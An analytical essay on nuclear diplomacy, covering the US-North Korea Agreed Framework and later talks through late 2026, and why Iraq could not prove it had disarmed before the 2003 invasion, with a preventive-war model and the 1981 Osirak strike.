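Under the agreement, both governments would also lower barriers to trade and investment, open liaison offices and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States would give formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. The day before the signing, Clinton promised in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994) to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the interim energy.

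The deal's steps were cleverly ordered so that a government that broke its word at any stage would lose whatever the other side still owed it. This eased the commitment problem without requiring much trust between the two governments. North Korea had to freeze its plants at once, but it did not have to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors until a significant part of the first new reactor was complete. The key nuclear parts would arrive only after it had satisfied the inspectors, and the used fuel from 1994 would leave the country as they arrived. North Korea would have to dismantle its old reactors before the second new one was finished.

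It also meant the most important steps came last, so for years North Korea would keep both the used fuel and the plant that could extract plutonium from it.

### How both sides fell short

The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, to carry out the energy part of the agreement. South Korea and Japan were to pay for the reactors, and the United States paid mainly for the oil. The results below come mostly from the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

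| Promise | Result by January 2003 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant | The freeze held until December 2002 |
| North Korea lets the used fuel go into sealed containers, then abroad | Sealing ended in April 2000; the fuel never left |
| North Korea opens all its nuclear sites to inspectors | Not yet due |
| The consortium builds two light-water reactors | First concrete in August 2002; no reactor likely before 2008 |
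| The consortium ships 500,000 tonnes of oil a year | Shipments stopped in November 2002 |
| Both governments open liaison offices, then exchange ambassadors | No offices; Washington eased some sanctions in June 2000 |
| The United States gives assurances against nuclear threats | A joint statement in October 2000; contrary signals in 2002 |

Washington fell behind almost from the beginning. Many members of Congress thought the deal rewarded bad behaviour, and Congress did not fund important parts of it. From 1998 it also required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before any money went to the consortium. The legal arrangements for the reactors took longer than expected. The two governments also quarrelled about inspections. The IAEA needed three or four years to complete them, so Washington wanted North Korea to start cooperating earlier than the deal required.

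These delays reflected the two sides' different aims for the agreement. Washington saw it mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hecker cites the Korea specialists Robert Carlin and John Lewis, who thought Pyongyang cared most about the promise of normal relations. Of its promises, the United States was slowest to deliver on normal relations, which North Korea seems to have valued most.

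North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. The agreement did not cover missiles, but the launch damaged relations and set back the work on the reactors. North Korea also explored uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. Hecker writes that it violated both the agreement and its treaty commitments by buying export-controlled equipment abroad.

Relations improved briefly at the end of Clinton's presidency. After the rocket launch, Perry, by then out of office, led a policy review that recommended following the first agreement with others. In October 2000 North Korea's second-ranking official visited the White House, and the two governments declared that neither had "hostile intent" towards the other. Later that month Secretary of State Madeleine Albright met Kim Jong Il in Pyongyang. The administration was close to another deal when Clinton's term ended.

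George W. Bush's administration disliked the Agreed Framework from the start. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was seeking the technology to enrich uranium. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later wrote that this intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". The administration could instead have demanded that North Korea stop and kept the rest of the deal.

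American officials raised the matter in Pyongyang in October 2002 and announced that the North Koreans had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea denied having said so. The consortium stopped delivering oil in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its plants and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first country to do so.

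The events of 2002 also show why North Korea put little trust in American assurances. In January Bush called the country part of an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review listed it among those the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against. In September the administration published a strategy of striking first at states developing weapons of mass destruction, and named North Korea in it. American officials said several times that they did not intend to attack, and they may have meant it. But Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's chief negotiator at the October meeting, told them that if his country disarmed under American pressure, "we will become like Yugoslavia or Afghanistan's Taliban, to be beaten to death".

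Clinton's promises to North Korea in October 2000 lasted about fifteen months. Abandoning them so soon did not help the United States build the reputation for restraint that Cebul and his colleagues recommend. No American president could bind the next one, and North Korea could not enforce the promises.

### What the freeze prevented and what it cost

The small reactor would have made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 48 kilograms during the eight-year freeze, enough for about eight bombs. The fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 contained another 20 to 30 kilograms, so on a cautious estimate the agreement denied it the plutonium for about a dozen bombs.

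Most published figures are much higher. According to the Arms Control Association, Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea, believed that North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003 without the deal. Hecker gives a similar number for 2010. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator in 1994, said at a 2014 panel that North Korea's three reactors together could have produced around 200 kilograms of plutonium, which the Arms Control Association equates to about 40 bombs a year.

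These higher figures assume that North Korea would have finished the two larger reactors. It might have, since construction was well advanced by 1994. But it had already lost its Soviet-bloc aid, and in the following years it suffered natural disasters and a famine that killed between 600,000 and 3 million people. A hundred weapons is better treated as an estimate of what North Korea might have built if everything had gone well for the programme.

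Some of the effects outlasted the deal. North Korea never completed the larger reactors, and corrosion ruined much of the equipment in its idle fuel plant. But the used fuel was still in North Korea when the inspectors left, and the country could extract the plutonium within months. Hecker estimated that by 2010 the country had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2014) puts American aid from 1995 to 2008 at over $1.3 billion. Just over half of that was food and about 40 per cent was energy.

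| Type of American aid, 1995–2013 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Food (about 2.26 million tonnes) | 708 |
| Fuel oil under the Agreed Framework | 404 |
| Fuel oil under the later Six-Party Talks | 146 |
| Disabling nuclear plants | 45 |
| Medical supplies and other aid | 11 |
| **Total** | **1,314** |

Almost all of this had arrived by the end of 2008. Officially, the food had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the Clinton administration used it to bring North Korea to negotiations and make it more cooperative in them. The food probably also helped feed millions of people, although the government controlled who received it and multiple sources said some of it was routinely resold.

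The oil is the better measure of what the freeze cost. It came to about $50 million a year, or about $50 million for each bomb's worth of plutonium that the small reactor did not make. Whether or not the payments amounted to extortion, they were tiny compared with American defence spending.

### The Six-Party Talks and the first tests

After the collapse, the Bush administration refused to negotiate with North Korea one to one. It worked with China to set up the Six-Party Talks, which began in 2003 and also included South Korea, Japan and Russia. North Korea joined only because China pressed it to. By then North Korea wanted Washington to believe it already had a bomb. In January 2004, officials at Yongbyon let Hecker hold a sealed glass jar containing nearly half a pound of plutonium.

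In September 2005 the six governments issued a joint statement. North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons, and the others said they were willing to supply energy and to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time".

That same month the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean business. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and other banks became reluctant to deal with the country. American officials called this law enforcement, separate from the talks. North Korea saw the action as a breach of the agreement it had just signed and left the talks. It launched a long-range missile in July 2006 and tested its first nuclear device in October.

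The explosion yielded slightly less than 1 kiloton, compared with about 21 for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the Bush administration also began the direct talks it had refused for six years. Hecker thinks that American domestic politics, including the Republicans' losses in that autumn's congressional elections, may have mattered more than the test, but North Korea concluded that testing a bomb had brought about the talks.

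Under a February 2007 plan, North Korea shut down Yongbyon again and began disabling the plants there. The other five governments promised energy aid worth a million tonnes of fuel oil, delivered in stages as North Korea made progress. Washington also helped it recover the money frozen in Macau. By the end of 2008 the United States had delivered its full share of 200,000 tonnes. Japan delivered nothing because it wanted North Korea to settle the cases of Japanese citizens it had abducted. In all, about three-quarters of the promised aid arrived.

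The talks then stalled because North Korea and the United States could not agree on how inspectors would verify what North Korea had done. In April 2009, a few months after Barack Obama took office, North Korea launched another long-range rocket. When the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the talks. Its second nuclear test, in May, yielded an estimated 2 to 4 kilotons.

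The Obama administration made one more deal, on 29 February 2012. North Korea would stop testing and let inspectors monitor important parts of its programme, and the United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food. Sixteen days later, North Korea announced it would launch a satellite. American negotiators had reportedly warned it the year before that they would treat a satellite launch as a violation, because satellite rockets use the same technology as long-range missiles. North Korea went ahead with the launch on 13 April, and both sides abandoned the deal. It carried out its third nuclear test in February 2013.

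### Did North Korea always mean to cheat?

Among the sceptics, the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* counts five major agreements with North Korea, all of which collapsed, and argues that North Korea used the prospect of disarmament to obtain oil, food and relief from American restrictions. Victor Cha, another sceptic, took part in the Six-Party Talks for the Bush administration. He said at the 2014 panel that the United States had tried just about everything, but "North Korea does not want to dance".

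Hecker and Gallucci think the United States had a workable limit on North Korea's programme and was wrong to abandon it. Neither denies that North Korea misbehaved, and Hecker calls the evidence for its enrichment work "overwhelming". But he criticises the American response because enrichment would have taken years to produce a bomb, whereas the plutonium at Yongbyon could do so in months. By ending the deal over enrichment, he argues, Washington left North Korea free to use the plutonium.

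The freeze is good evidence for Hecker's side. North Korea kept its plutonium plants shut under inspection for eight years, though it could have expelled the inspectors at any time, as it eventually did. In 1999 it also announced a pause in long-range missile tests, and it kept to this until 2006, despite several years of hostility from the Bush administration. A government that wanted only to gain time for its weapons would hardly have left its best source of plutonium idle for so long.

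The enrichment work supports the sceptics, but not conclusively. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his memoirs that North Korea got centrifuge technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan in the late 1990s. Clinton was still in office, so Bush's hostility can't explain why North Korea acquired it. But by then the United States was late with its side of the deal, and a government that feared being cheated would have wanted a second option as much as one that planned to cheat.

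Knowing how large the enrichment programme was in 2002 would help to settle this. When Hecker wrote his essay, he believed that North Korea had never enriched uranium on an industrial scale. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed him a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which they said had 2,000 centrifuges. The plant proved that North Korea had got much further than he had thought, but it is weak evidence of how far the programme had got by 2002.

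The agreement would have been a fairer test if it had survived. North Korea would have had to open all its sites and account for its past plutonium before it received the nuclear parts for the first reactor. If it had always meant to keep a secret stock, it would then have had to stall or be caught. Construction was years behind schedule, and the agreement ended before North Korea faced this choice.

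For the period after 2003, the sceptics have the stronger argument. In late 2006 North Korean officials told Hecker that they now considered their country a nuclear power and would discuss arms control but not one-sided disarmament. In September 2007, while North Korea was negotiating about its own reactor, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. Hecker considers the evidence overwhelming that North Korea had built the Syrian reactor. North Korea left the talks in 2009, after the United States had delivered its full share of the oil, and in 2012 it broke a new deal within weeks, despite a warning.

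Most plausibly, North Korea's aims changed, or at least hardened. In the 1990s it was willing to limit its programme in exchange for better relations, while keeping a second route to a bomb open in case relations did not improve. Once it had a bomb, it would still pause its programme in return for concessions, but it would probably not give up the weapons themselves. Hecker himself concluded that no offer would persuade it to do so.

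However, the case for the freeze holds even if North Korea intended all along to build an arsenal. The country still had to wait eight years for most of its plutonium, and it never finished its largest reactors. The policy that replaced the freeze gave the United States neither disarmament nor inspectors.

### The position in late 2026

North Korea carried out three more nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017, then stopped testing but kept producing warheads. *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that the North has assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January 2026 that the North was making enough material for up to 20 weapons a year. Before the 1994 freeze, it could make enough for about one a year.

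These numbers are uncertain because no inspector has worked in the country since 2009. In September 2026 the IAEA used satellite images and North Korea's own photographs to identify a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. A centrifuge hall is easier to hide than a reactor, which gives off heat, so there may be others.

North Korea also has a protector again. In 2024 it signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia, and it has helped Russia in its war against Ukraine. *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that trade with Russia and China appears to be feeding something of an economic boom. Monteiro traced the defiance of weak states after 1991 to the loss of such protectors, but regaining one has not made North Korea more compliant. It now needs American aid and sanctions relief much less than it did in 1994. It may also have income from theft. The FBI blames it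 for stealing $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times all the American aid it has received since 1995. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the present ruler, Kim Jong Un, called the accusation proof of American hostility.

President Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019. At their summit in Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted the sanctions in the five most damaging of its eleven resolutions. Trump refused because North Korea had other nuclear sites. Kim has since demanded more. He said in September 2025 that he would consider talks if the United States first gave up on disarming him, and he took a similar position in February 2026.

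In his second term, Trump has repeatedly tried to restart the talks. The Korean journalist Kim (2026), in *트럼프, 김정은에 만나자 요청했지만⋯北 조건 내걸어 무산*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 21 November on these attempts. Kim Jong Un did not respond to approaches by telephone or through other channels. White House officials then had someone hand a letter to a North Korean diplomat in the street outside his mission in New York. The diplomat later threw it down, unopened, in front of an American representative at a United Nations meeting.

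According to the same report, American officials considered offering North Korea a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices like those promised in 1994, and a statement that did not call on it to scrap its nuclear programme. In return, North Korea would limit its nuclear and missile tests. The officials hoped for a meeting around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, but North Korea set conditions they could not accept, as The Korea Times' *Was Seoul in the dark over Trump-Kim summit bid?* (2026) also reports. An administration official denied any push for a meeting, and the White House says its policy on denuclearisation has not changed.

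Washington publicly offers talks without preconditions while keeping complete denuclearisation as its goal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed the goal with Japan and South Korea on 30 October. Two weeks later he said that Kim was not an expansionist and only wanted his regime to survive. South Korea went further in July, when its unification minister said that it would no longer insist on denuclearisation as a condition for talks.

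Many specialists now favour a freeze before disarmament. Joseph DeTrani, a former CIA official, told O'Connor that another summit was possible if Trump did not focus it on complete disarmament, and that the aim should be to halt the nuclear and missile programmes in exchange for sanctions relief. The South Korean scholar Moon Chung-in also wants arms control to come before elimination, as he told Bahk (2026) in *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*. Even Cha, who was sceptical in 2014, argues for a "cold peace" that sets disarmament aside for now.

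Opponents fear this would vindicate Kim. Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, expects that Kim would spend the proceeds on his armed forces. It would also send an awkward signal to other governments, because the United States has been at war with Iran in 2026 with the declared aim of keeping it from ever getting a nuclear weapon.

A freeze would achieve less now than it did in 1994. The 1994 freeze left North Korea with at most one or two bombs, and inspectors could check it by watching a few large buildings. A freeze today would leave about 60 warheads in place, and inspectors would have to search for enrichment plants. Michiru Nishida, a former Japanese diplomat whose argument Croucher reports, doubts that Kim would agree to anything merely because Washington lowered its goal. If the accounts of November's failed approach are right, American officials were prepared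 to soften their demand, but Kim still asked for more than they would give.

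## Why did the United States invade Iraq over weapons it did not have?

When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, it already had enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States did not attack North Korea, but two months later it invaded Iraq, which had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and no longer had a nuclear programme. President George W. Bush had demanded proof that Iraq was disarmed, and Saddam Hussein's government never produced any that the United States would accept.

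### Disarmament without witnesses

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after the fighting over Kuwait stopped, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, and it now made lifting these sanctions depend on what the inspectors found. A serious breach would also end the ceasefire.

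According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam assumed that inspectors would make a few visits, as the IAEA's had before the Gulf War, and then certify that Iraq had no banned weapons. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. So in 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could later have proved it had done so.

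Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, draws on them to describe how Iraq dealt with weapons inspectors. When inspectors produced evidence, Iraq admitted little beyond what they could already show. To hide the purpose of a centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, Iraqi engineers stripped the building to its frame, took away the topsoil and built an exact copy with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat" and assumed that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

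After refusing long-term monitoring for two years, Saddam accepted it in November 1993, hoping the Council would lift the sanctions immediately. France and Russia wanted to ease them in stages as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to force a decision, then backed down.

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to the inspectors. The Iraqi government didn't know how much he would reveal, so it decided to disclose its secrets first. Officials packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a chicken farm that Kamil owned, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had been genuinely trying to come clean while saving face, and that its major concealment operations ended in 1995. But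 the documents described a larger biological weapons effort than the United Nations had suspected, and Western governments concluded at the time that Iraq was very good at deceiving them. Kamil also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, as Newsweek reported in 2003, but this claim had much less influence.

UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden things, and asked to visit military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998, gave way in November when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, and then changed his mind again. The inspectors left on 16 December because four days of American and British air strikes were about to start. Iraq had obstructed them but did not throw them out, although some accounts say it did.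 Saddam then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

### What the sanctions did to Iraqis

Before 1990 Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. The sanctions still allowed it to buy food and medicine, but stopped it from selling the oil that had paid for them. The Gulf War had done more damage to Iraq's infrastructure than American officials had expected or admitted. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how the sanctions deepened the resulting humanitarian crisis and punished civilians for the acts of a government they could hardly influence.

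In April 1995 the Security Council offered a way round this, called Oil-for-Food. Iraq could sell up to $1 billion of oil every ninety days and spend the money on food and medicine. Saddam refused for months because he wanted the sanctions lifted completely, and the programme did not start until late 1996.

The most cited measure of the harm is a survey that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published with the Iraqi government in 1999. It found that deaths before age five in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in mortality had continued.

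A similar estimate, that half a million Iraqi children had died, was already famous. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, about the reported deaths. She replied that the price was "worth it", an answer she later regretted. The estimate came from a smaller survey in Baghdad, and one of the researchers withdrew it in 1997 after a follow-up failed to confirm it.

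The UNICEF estimate was accepted for longer, but large surveys after the invasion found no sign of such a jump in child deaths. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli, in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017), conclude that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 data. The half-million figure is therefore no longer credible. The sanctions still impoverished a country of some 20 million people for over a decade, but nobody has a reliable count of how many they killed.

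The false number turned much of the world against the sanctions, as Saddam wanted, and helped convince people in Washington that the policy could not last.

### From containment to invasion

By 2000 Iraq was widely evading the sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, calculated that Saddam had raised more than $11 billion outside the permitted channels since the early 1990s. About $7.5 billion came from trade deals with other governments, and $2 billion from kickbacks and surcharges on Oil-for-Food contracts. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's 2004 report, judges that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

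After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration would no longer tolerate this. Others thought containment could be repaired. *Winning Without War* (Cortright, Lopez and Millar, 2002) argued five months before the invasion that inspections and sanctions had worked, and proposed closer monitoring of Iraq's borders and of cargo at the Jordanian port of Aqaba.

In November 2002, under threat of war, Saddam let inspectors back in. Their chief, Hans Blix, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for the inspectors to interview. The inspectors found missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted limit, and began destroying them. They found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Pentagon warned that it could not keep its troops ready through the hot summer. The United States invaded on 20 March 2003.

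The Survey Group found no stockpiles, and the Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* notes that all the group's reports agreed on this. Iraq's ability to make the weapons had essentially ended in 1991, and its capacity to restart the nuclear programme had declined ever since. The group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild the programmes once sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied on interviews with prisoners who expected to face trial, so its finding about his intentions is much weaker than the one about the weapons.

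Cortright and his colleagues were therefore right about what inspections had achieved. It is harder to say whether containment would have held for another ten years, because it depended on other countries' willingness to keep enforcing it.

Historians still disagree about whether weapons were the main reason for the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two camps. One holds that Bush invaded to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons, which Iraq might also have given to terrorists. The other holds that he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second camp is right, better proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war. In March 2002, eight months before inspections resumed, Bush told a group of senators that "we're taking him out", referring to Saddam Hussein. Still, most of those who supported the war in Congress and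 elsewhere did so because they feared the weapons, and without that fear Bush would have found it much harder to start the war.

### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

The United States invaded partly because Iraq had left itself without proof that it had destroyed its weapons. After his capture, Saddam conceded to the FBI that he should have let the United Nations watch the destruction in 1991, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*.

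*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraq's government could not get sanctions lifted by denying its past weapons programmes, but made their lifting less likely whenever it admitted something new, because each admission proved that its previous declaration had been false.

Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials. They kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. An official who found an undeclared file had to consider that Saddam might punish whoever revealed it. Getting rid of the file was safer, but it left the inspectors with another gap in Iraq's accounts.

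Pauly accepts this but thinks it puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Saddam was right to fear what would follow an admission, since the 1995 disclosures brought more suspicion and more intrusive inspections.

Those inspections also threatened Saddam personally. The United States was trying to have him overthrown throughout the 1990s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) says that the CIA placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The palaces were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Inspectors who learned enough to clear Iraq would therefore also learn how he could be killed.

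Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that arms control requires inspections that reveal enough to satisfy the side that is checking, but not so much that it can use what it learns to attack. Suppose inspectors must see 90 per cent of the suspicious sites to be confident that there is no programme, but the government becomes easy to overthrow once they have seen 60 per cent. Then no level of inspection suits both sides, even if the government has no programme. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like the palaces.

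A better-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. According to the FBI's account of his interrogation, he misled the world about his weapons because he feared another Iranian invasion. In testimony reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, also said that Saddam had deliberately been ambiguous about whether he had such weapons.

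Pauly found no new evidence of a bluff in the recordings, and Coe and Vaynman think investigators mistook a fear of overthrow for one. A bluff is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's official position that it had no banned weapons. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of some 12,000 pages saying so. Saddam said the same in private, telling his inner circle shortly before the bombing of 1998, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He certainly feared Iran and may have welcomed some doubt about his arsenal, but after his capture he had good reason to present a catastrophic mistake as a strategy.

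American policy gave Saddam little to gain from clearing up the doubt about his weapons. In March 1997 Albright, by then Secretary of State, said that sanctions should not necessarily end even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam from power. This was a severe case of the problem of assurance. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said that his strategy could have worked only if Iraq could believe that sanctions would end, and that no American leader was politically able to end them.

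The explanation changes over the period. In 1991 Iraq hid its past weapons programmes because it expected to get away with it. From 1995 Saddam was more willing to disclose old programmes, but not to compromise his own security, and he increasingly doubted that anything would bring relief from sanctions. By early 2003 he probably could not have prevented the invasion. Bush said privately at the time, "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway."

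### A model of preventive war

In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro argue that even sensible governments could have ended up fighting the war, though many people regard the invasion as plainly irrational. They rely on a model from their article *Known Unknowns* (2014).

The weaker state moves first by deciding whether to start a weapons programme, which costs it money now and produces a weapon only later. The stronger state can't see this decision, though it may pick up signs of a programme. It then chooses whether to attack. If it doesn't attack and the programme exists, the weaker state eventually gets a weapon and the stronger state can no longer coerce it.

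If the stronger state could see everything the weaker state did, there would be no war. It could threaten to attack as soon as a weapons programme began. The weaker state wouldn't start one, because it would be paying for a weapon it would never get to use, and so the stronger state would have no reason to attack. This holds however dangerous the weapon would be. If war would be worse for the stronger state than living with the weapon, its threat would not be credible and the weaker state would arm, but there would still be no war.

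Secrecy changes this, because the weaker state may hope to finish the weapon before anyone notices. The stronger state knows this and may attack on suspicion.

The model also accounts for the different treatment of North Korea. A war there would have been far more destructive, because North Korea had artillery aimed at Seoul. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, since the United States could do little to North Korea even before it had one. Washington expected an easy war against Iraq and thought a great deal was at stake.

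### When an attack pays

Suppose the feared weapon would do the stronger state 100 units of harm, and a war to prevent it would do 20. If *p* is the chance that the programme exists, holding back does the state 100*p* units of harm on average, and attacking does 20. Attacking is therefore less harmful to the state on average when *p* is above 20 per cent.

| Cost of the weapon to the stronger state | Cost of the war | Attack pays if the chance of a programme is above |
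|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% |

American military superiority made war look easy, which moved Washington from the first row towards the second. It moved towards the third after the attacks of 2001 made a weapon in hostile hands look more dangerous. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe as a certainty. His position was extreme, but an official who believed the numbers in the second or third row would have come close to it.

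A low threshold for attacking makes mistakes likely. A state that attacks whenever the chance of a programme is 3 per cent will find no programme 97 times in 100.

Weaker states also react to the threshold. If the stronger state would lose only 2 from a war, they know that a slight suspicion could get them attacked, and few will risk a secret programme. If more than 2 in 100 took the risk, the stronger state would attack every suspect and the programmes would be pointless. If fewer did, it would leave suspects alone and more would be tempted. In the simplest version of the model, the share of suspects with a programme therefore settles near the threshold. When the stronger state loses so little from war, the threat of attack deters nearly every weaker state from arming, so nearly every attack on a doubtful case hits a state without a programme. This is why Debs and Monteiro conclude that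 more effective preventive wars are more likely to strike states that are not arming.

A lower cost of war also makes innocence harder to prove. Suppose the stronger state initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a weapons programme exists, and that inspectors would find an existing one half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 33 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent threshold for a war that costs 20. If inspectors would find 90 per cent of programmes, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9 per cent, which prevents a war that costs 20 but not one that costs 2. To bring the chance below 2 per cent, they would have to be able to find about 98 per cent of programmes, which in Iraq would have meant searching even Saddam's private rooms.

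US intelligence on Iraq in 2002 was near the uninformative end of this range. Iraq had hidden its nuclear programme so well before 1991 that analysts expected to see little direct evidence of a new one. Coe and Vaynman write that American intelligence agencies based their conclusion that Iraq was still seeking weapons almost entirely on presumption.

The sum treats the war as certain to remove the threat. If war works only half the time, the threshold rises from 20 per cent to 40. The sum also treats every weapons programme as certain to succeed, and it leaves out the option of waiting for better information. It puts no value on the lives of people in the country under attack. And it relies on the attacker's own estimates, although a government that wants a war can overstate the harm the weapon would do and understate the harm of the war.

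### Did Washington misjudge the war?

The political scientist David Lake thinks such misjudgements were central. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, he argued that rational bargaining models explain much of the conflict, but that the war showed scholars need to pay more attention to how leaders actually think. He made three objections in his exchange with Debs and Monteiro.

He doubted that uncertainty was the problem, because almost everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons, and the players in a model act on what they believe. Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials were not certain Iraq had a programme, but could not rule one out and feared that they would not detect a future one in time.

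Lake also found it strange that Saddam did so little to show that he had no weapons when war was plainly coming. He thought Saddam was sending signals to several audiences at once, including Iran and Iraq's Shia majority. Debs and Monteiro accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that Saddam had faced the same audiences for more than a decade without an invasion. They argued that confusion over his signals did not cause the war, because the war could have happened without it.

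His last objection was that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but not the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. He suspected this was deliberate, because an honest estimate would have lost the administration public support. Debs and Monteiro said much less about this objection than about the other two, but it is the most damaging. Their theory attributes the attack to its low expected cost but does not explain why that expectation was so wrong.

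In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, guessed that a war might cost $100–200 billion. The White House distanced itself from the figure, and its budget director later suggested $50–60 billion. The Congressional Research Service put the actual cost at $815 billion by 2014. In 2008 the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes had estimated a cost of $3 trillion, counting veterans' care and damage to the wider economy. About 4,500 American service members died. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, recorded more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians killed by the end of 2011.

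Even Lindsey's highest guess was about a quarter of the direct cost. If an attacker expects a war to cost 20 and it costs 80, the threshold for attacking should have been 80 per cent instead of 20. By March 2003, nearly four months of inspections in Iraq had found almost nothing, and the evidence fell far short of that threshold.

The invasion did end any chance that Saddam would build a bomb. It may also have influenced Libya's decision to disarm that December.

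### Do strikes on nuclear programmes work?

A government that fears another country's weapons programme can bomb the facilities instead of occupying the country. Israel did this on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak research reactor, which France had supplied. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said his successors would do the same in similar circumstances.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq never made a bomb. The attack destroyed Saddam's reactor, and he told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Pauly writes that this closed off the plutonium route and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges. Iraq turned instead to separating uranium with electromagnets, and first succeeded in January 1986.

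The case against the raid is that Iraq tried much harder afterwards. Saddam had told his scientists to explore a nuclear weapons option in 1979, but they drew up concrete plans only after the bombing. He gave the programme more resources and hid it. By 1987 it had a group dedicated to building a bomb. Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the reactor posed much danger, since French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it.

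Both sides are partly right, because the raid closed one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. Braut-Hegghammer and the historian Gudrun Harrer each conclude that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, so it is hard to call the raid a lasting success. It may have delayed Iraq by several years, but nobody knows how fast the country would have progressed without it.

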